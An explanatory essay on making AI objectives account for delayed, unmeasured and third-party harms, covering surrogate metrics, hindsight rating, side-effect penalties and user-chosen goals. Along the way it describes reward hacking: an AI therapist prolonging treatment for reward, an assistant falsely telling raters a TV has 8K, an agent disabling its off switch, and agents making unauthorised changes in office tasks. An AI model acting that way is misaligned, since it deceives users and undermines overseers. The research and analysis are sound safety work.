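| One step, immediate reward only | Manipulation that pays off only later | Delayed and cumulative harms, and influence that is rewarded at once |
| Long horizon, rewarded for engagement or retention | Harms that reduce later use, such as lost trust | Changes that make people easier to satisfy, and harms that don't reduce use |
| Long horizon with a penalty for shifting preferences | Shifts away from the chosen baseline | Harms that leave preferences unchanged, such as lost sleep |
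| One step plus an overseer's forecast | Hidden multi-step plans, and slow harms that the overseer foresees | Slow harms that the overseer doesn't foresee, and single actions that mislead the overseer |

A long horizon seems most useful where a harm reliably lowers the system's later reward and the system has little power to change what people want. A system that controls a factory's machinery might fit this description, since neglected maintenance eventually stops production. A companion chatbot fits it badly, because its users' attachment can raise its reward for years.

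The length of the horizon may make no difference to harm done to other people. An irrigation system that drains a village's wells loses no reward, whether its reward covers one harvest or forty. An overseer could protect the village only by knowing about the wells and giving the villagers' water some weight in the forecast.

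## Ways to bring delayed and omitted harms into the objective

An overseer who has to forecast how tonight's recommendations will affect someone's sleep next year needs evidence. One kind is a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for the later outcome. Medical researchers often use surrogates. When testing a drug to prevent heart disease, for example, they might measure cholesterol after a few months instead of waiting years to see who falls ill.

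### When an early signal can replace a late one

A surrogate can fully replace the late outcome only if it captures the whole effect of an action on that outcome. If cholesterol is the surrogate for heart disease, for example, then once you know someone's cholesterol, knowing whether they took a drug should not change your estimate of their risk. If the drug lowers cholesterol but also raises blood pressure, judging it by cholesterol alone will make it look better than it is.

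Optimising a surrogate can make it a worse predictor of the long-term outcome. Suppose 20% of a feed's users save a post, and 60% of them come back the following month, compared with 40% of the other users. Overall, 44% return. The designers then reward the feed for saves, and it learns to favour posts captioned "save this for later". The share of users who save a post doubles to 40%. If 60% of savers and 40% of the others still came back, the overall return rate would rise to 48%. But people who save a post because of its caption may be no keener on the feed than they were before, in which case the rate stays at 44%.

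In their work on podcast recommendations, Zhang and colleagues target the number of days on which someone listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. They treat each day's listening as an imperfect clue to that total, so they don't rely on a perfect surrogate. Their model learns from the complete records of older shows how early listening relates to later listening. For a new show, it updates its estimate every day and tracks how uncertain the estimate is. On shows outside its training data, its predictions were fairly accurate after ten days of data.

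In simulations based on real listening records, this method did almost as well as a hypothetical one that had all 60 days of data at once. A simpler method that measured only whether listeners came back the next day fell further and further behind throughout the simulation.

Spotify then tested the method on hundreds of millions of users for two months. The existing ranking learned only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, while the new one also used incomplete records. With the new ranking, each recommendation of a recently released show led to over 50% more days of listening. Across all shows the gain was 7%, although slightly fewer recommendations led someone to try a show. Spotify now uses the method for its podcast recommendations.

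Without the records of older shows, the method did about as badly in simulations as waiting 60 days for each result. Researchers have to observe a late outcome before they can learn its early signs, which is easy when the outcome takes 60 days. To find early signs of what ten years of use does to a child, they would need a ten-year study, and the product would probably have changed by the time they finished.

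### Searching for signals at Pinterest

In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs that occasional users of Pinterest, where people collect images, would start using it more often. They studied people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving images and exploring related ones predicted this change, even after the researchers adjusted for how many images people saw and how they usually behaved. Clicking on many images also predicted it before the adjustment, but was associated with a lower chance of it afterwards.

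The company also tried penalising images that people opened and left within a second. The home feed's overall results improved, but over a longer period, less active users used the site less. For them, a visit of half a second to a second was apparently not such a bad sign. When the researchers lowered the threshold to half a second, the trend became positive for both less active and more active users.

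These tests lasted about a month and the gains were small, such as a 0.1% increase in weekly users from rewarding deeper sessions. A more serious limitation is that both Spotify and Pinterest chose later outcomes that measure continued use. Wang and colleagues call their target long-term user value, and their evidence links deeper exploration to longer sessions and longer sessions to quicker returns. Someone who found the site hard to stop using would show the same pattern, and even a perfect surrogate for retention would miss any harm that retention doesn't reflect.

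The same techniques could work for other outcomes, such as sleep, if companies measured them. A company could survey a random sample of users about their sleep for a year and search their early behaviour for warning signs. It would then have to keep surveying new samples, because a feed trained to avoid the warning signs might do so without protecting anyone's sleep.

### When a step towards the goal becomes the goal

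Rewarding early signs of success can also lead a system that plans ahead to avoid reaching the final goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask these patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for gradually longer periods. A system rewarded for each short success might never move on to longer ones, because a cured patient leaves and provides no further reward.

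Their mathematical version needs only three states. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the system waits an average of 100 days for a patient, with a reward of 0. It then spends a day on exercises, worth −1 because they are unpleasant. The next day the patient is cured, which is worth 100, and the wait begins again. Now suppose the designers give the exercises a reward of 1 instead of −1 to encourage progress:

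| What the system does | True reward per day | Proxy reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Cures each patient and waits for the next | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Repeats the exercises with one patient for ever | −1 | 1 |

In a problem where a cure is worth 100 points, a change of two points makes the worst possible behaviour score highest. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends can have this effect in their example if the goal is valuable enough and occurs rarely enough. They expect the same problem in other settings where a system can't reach the goal often but can easily repeat an unrewarding step towards it.

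The confusion can arise without anyone adding a bonus. People who compare two short clips of a system's behaviour tend to prefer the one that looks more promising, but the standard method of learning rewards treats this preference as evidence of immediate reward. In an earlier experiment that Marklund and colleagues discuss, an agent trained this way on the video game Montezuma's Revenge had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

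A system with a long horizon can gain by keeping a patient doing exercises, because the reward for exercises already includes the value of the expected cure and the system collects it again every day. One-step training such as MONA avoids this problem if the overseer's forecasts are accurate, because the overseer then values a cured patient more than one who is still doing exercises. With a longer horizon, designers can instead reward the system for reaching a stage of treatment and subtract that reward when it leaves the stage, so another day of the same exercises earns nothing extra.

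### Judging advice after its consequences

People who rate an assistant's advice immediately have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice can influence their guess. If a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, an assistant can get a good rating by falsely saying that a cheap one has it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the rating later, after showing the rater a simulated outcome:

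1. The assistant advises a customer.
2. A simulated customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A language model simulates the result, such as whether the television has the right resolution.
4. The rater judges the advice in the light of that result.

The researchers also used a language model as the rater and collected 11,000 comparisons for each task. They scored the outcome as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked what the customer needed. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $800 when a suitable television cost $600 would score 0.75. When a small open model learned from immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the outcome score fell below zero, whereas both rose when it learned from hindsight ratings.

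They then tested two trained assistants on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared these assistants by immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second one.

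Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulation is inaccurate. The simulator isn't given the conversation, so nothing the assistant writes can make the forecast more favourable. This removes the incentive to mislead the rater about the future, but the assistant could still learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that one brand of television never breaks, training will favour advice to buy that brand.

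The larger problem for slow harms is what the simulation leaves out. Here, it covered only a single purchase and a few product features. For the woman who quarrelled with her sister, it would have to predict a relationship over months and show the rater how things went for the sister. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple query to a model may not capture complicated causes over a long period. If the simulator doesn't represent sleep, its account of a user's next year will leave out exhaustion, however carefully the rater reads it.

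Hindsight also doesn't solve the problem of changed preferences, because the viewer who became devoted to flat-earth videos would probably rate the feed very highly.

### Penalising lost options

Surrogates and simulations work best for harms someone has already thought of. A *side-effect penalty* is meant to be more general. It discourages a system from changing what is possible, so designers don't have to list everything that could go wrong. The system maximises its task reward minus β times a measure of how far the world has moved from a baseline, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

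*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures side effects by how easily the system could still reach other states of the world. In the simplest version, a state's reachability is 1 if the system can eventually reach it and 0 if it can't. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline.

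*Attainable utility preservation* uses a set of extra goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty for taking action a in situation s as

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

where Qᵢ is the most reward the system could expect from then on if it pursued extra goal i. The penalty covers gains as well as losses, because a system that disabled its off switch would become better able to pursue many goals.

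The extra goals don't have to resemble what the designers care about. Breaking a machine in a factory interferes with many goals, probably including the right one. In small simulated worlds, Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in a more complicated simulation.

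Suppose the well on the farm from earlier starts with 20 metres of water and never refills, and heavy pumping removes a metre a year. Counting whole metres, the system can reach 21 water levels at the start but only 20 after a year of heavy pumping, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/21, or about 0.05. For attainable utility preservation, suppose the extra goals are to have as many metres of water as possible and to paint the barn. A year of heavy pumping reduces how well the system can achieve the first goal by 1 and doesn't affect the second, so the penalty is 1.

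### The baseline and the horizon of a penalty

The size of the penalty over time depends on the baseline. An *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the system had never acted. A *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the system had skipped only its latest action.

| Baseline | Penalty in year 1 | Penalty in year 10 | Penalty in year 20 | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
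| Inaction | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 10 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Heavy pumping adds 2 points of harvest a year. With β at 30, the stepwise penalty is only 1.43 points a year, so the system pumps heavily until the well is dry. With the inaction baseline, lowering the water by a metre in the first year incurs a penalty of 1.43 points in each of the 20 years, so the system pumps lightly until the last year. A β above 42 would also prevent the damage with the stepwise baseline, but designers would need some idea of how serious the damage was before choosing such a high value.

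Krakovna and colleagues favour the stepwise baseline because the alternatives cause strange behaviour. In one test, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. With an inaction baseline, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. With the starting state as the baseline, an agent took a dish of sushi off a belt to stop a hungry person from eating it, because eating it would have changed the world from its starting state.

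The stepwise baseline can also miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact on the next step, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The remedy is to simulate and compare two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the current step on. Turner and colleagues compared them at a single future step, which misses effects that arrive later. Krakovna and colleagues compared all future steps but discounted them. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, permanent damage that begins in a year has only 2.6% of the weight of damage that begins today, so the penalty can also have too short a horizon.

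Slow recovery causes a similar problem. If rain would refill the farm's aquifer in 50 years, the simplest version of relative reachability gives no penalty for draining it, because every water level remains reachable eventually.

Relative reachability, like other penalties for changing the surroundings, can protect the village's wells only if the system's model represents them. Even then, attainable utility preservation may not protect them. It measures the system's own ability to pursue other goals, as *Be Considerate* (2021) explains, and an irrigation system may have no use for the village's water. The paper describes related work that rewards an agent according to a person's *empowerment*, roughly how much control that person has over what happens next.

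Choosing β is difficult because harvests and lost options are measured in different units. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an alternative in which designers state how much of the main objective the system may sacrifice to reduce side effects. At the farm, an allowance of 20% would be just enough to permit light pumping every year, which yields a harvest of 8 instead of 10. The system learns from people's feedback which side effects to avoid. That feedback may arrive late, and the villagers can give it only if someone asks them.

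### Side effects of language-model agents

Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical outside tiny simulated worlds. Research on language-model agents mostly uses simpler checks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) checks whether the user authorised each change an agent makes. It tested 11 models that were current earlier in 2026 on 201 office tasks. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Many of the unauthorised changes involved ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two emails fitted the description. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

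Other work considers whether an agent can undo what it does. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates actions that an agent can reverse exactly from those it can only compensate for and those it can't repair at all. It argues that once an agent has acted, better planning can't remove the burden of putting things right. *POLAR* (2026) scores actions similarly, giving zero to those that irreversibly use something up or affect the outside world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation by penalising actions that several evaluators score very differently from a cautious default.

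These checks can miss harm that accumulates, just as filters that check one chatbot reply at a time can. The app that sends a promotional message every day would pass an authorisation check each time because the company asked for the messages. A reversibility check might flag the messages, since nobody can unsend them, but it would score the hundredth the same as the first unless it kept a running total.

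### Who decides what is good for someone

All these methods require someone to decide which effects matter. Denton and colleagues want developers to train assistants to support long-term well-being. One objection is that this is paternalistic. An adult may know that an assistant flatters her and want it to continue, and it isn't clear why a company should overrule her because of its theory of a good life.

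The company may also be wrong about her. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. The assistant can't tell which is true from her choice alone. Companies also have a financial interest in the answer, and could claim that whatever keeps customers coming back is good for them. Overruling people may also reduce their agency, which is one of the things Denton and colleagues want to protect.

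These are good reasons not to let companies choose people's goals for them, but they don't justify training on immediate ratings. That also involves a choice about what counts, and it favours what people want in the moment over what they want on reflection. A company can avoid much of the problem by asking users what they want over a longer period. For example, someone could tell a video feed that she wants to stop watching by midnight, and the feed's objective would then penalise later viewing. Because she may change her mind after midnight, the feed could let her tighten the limit at once but make her wait until the next day to relax it.

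User-chosen goals also have problems. A system rewarded for meeting them could gain by steering people towards easy ones, so it shouldn't also control how people set them. People can mistake a means for an end, as Alice would if she asked for more vegetables when she wanted better health. Many people will never change the company's default settings. And nobody can set a goal to avoid a harm they have never heard of, so companies would have to tell users what they had learned about long-term effects.

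The paternalism objection is weak when the harm falls on other people. Preventing a farm from draining a village's wells is not paternalistic towards the farmer. The villagers have a claim to be heard whatever the farmer chooses, so a political or legal process that includes them should make the decision. Letting users choose the goals therefore works well for adults making informed choices about their own lives, but it can't settle how a system should handle harm to other people.

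### Which omissions each method repairs

The four kinds of omission need different repairs:

| Method | Missing from the world model | Given no weight | Beyond the horizon | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | No | Only if the late outcome includes the harm | Yes, while the surrogate still predicts the outcome | No, because someone must first measure the late outcome |
| Simulated hindsight | Only if the simulator includes it | Yes, if the rater cares about it | As far as the simulation runs | Partly, by substituting a prediction |
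| Side-effect penalties | No | Yes, for harms that change what is possible | As far ahead as the penalty looks | No |
| User-chosen goals | No | Yes, for harms the user knows and cares about | Only with a forecast or surrogate | No |

The first and last columns are the weakest, because someone still has to notice what is missing and measure it. Combining methods helps only if they fill different gaps. For instance, a company that added a user's bedtime goal to a side-effect penalty still would not know whether its feed was making people sleep worse. A year-long sleep survey could provide that data and reveal early warning signs, and the user's goal could then determine how much weight the feed gives those signs.
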